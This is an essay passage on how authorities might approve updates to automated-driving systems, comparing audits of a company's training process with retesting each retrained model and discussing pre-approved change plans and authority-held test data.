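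According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training, testing, changes and monitoring, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Rerunning fewer tests would also save time. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) examines how to choose and order tests after an update, using a lane-following controller as its example. Skipping tests is riskier for a retrained network, because changing a detector's training data for snow can affect how it performs in sunshine.

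The evidence so far gives little support for trusting a good training process without testing the system it produces. In the driving-planner experiments by Li, Mao and colleagues, the same training method could give very different results when only the order of the data changed. An auditor who examined only the method could not have known which version was safe to release.

A company can also stop automated driving in snow until the new version passes, which is faster than releasing an untested update. For a driverless taxi, this reduces service but not safety. It doesn't work for automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car, because people will drive in snow anyway and would have less protection with the system off. The case for faster approval is therefore strongest for systems that assist a human driver.

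Testing every version seems justified, but a full review by the authority each time does not. Computers can run a fixed set of simulations overnight, while an official review may take months. If the authority approves a plan for changes in advance, the company can still test every version but avoid most of the wait. The authority could also hold some test data that the company never sees, so that engineers can't tune the detector to it. However, the plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so one written in 2015 would probably have included snow but not rented electric scooters.
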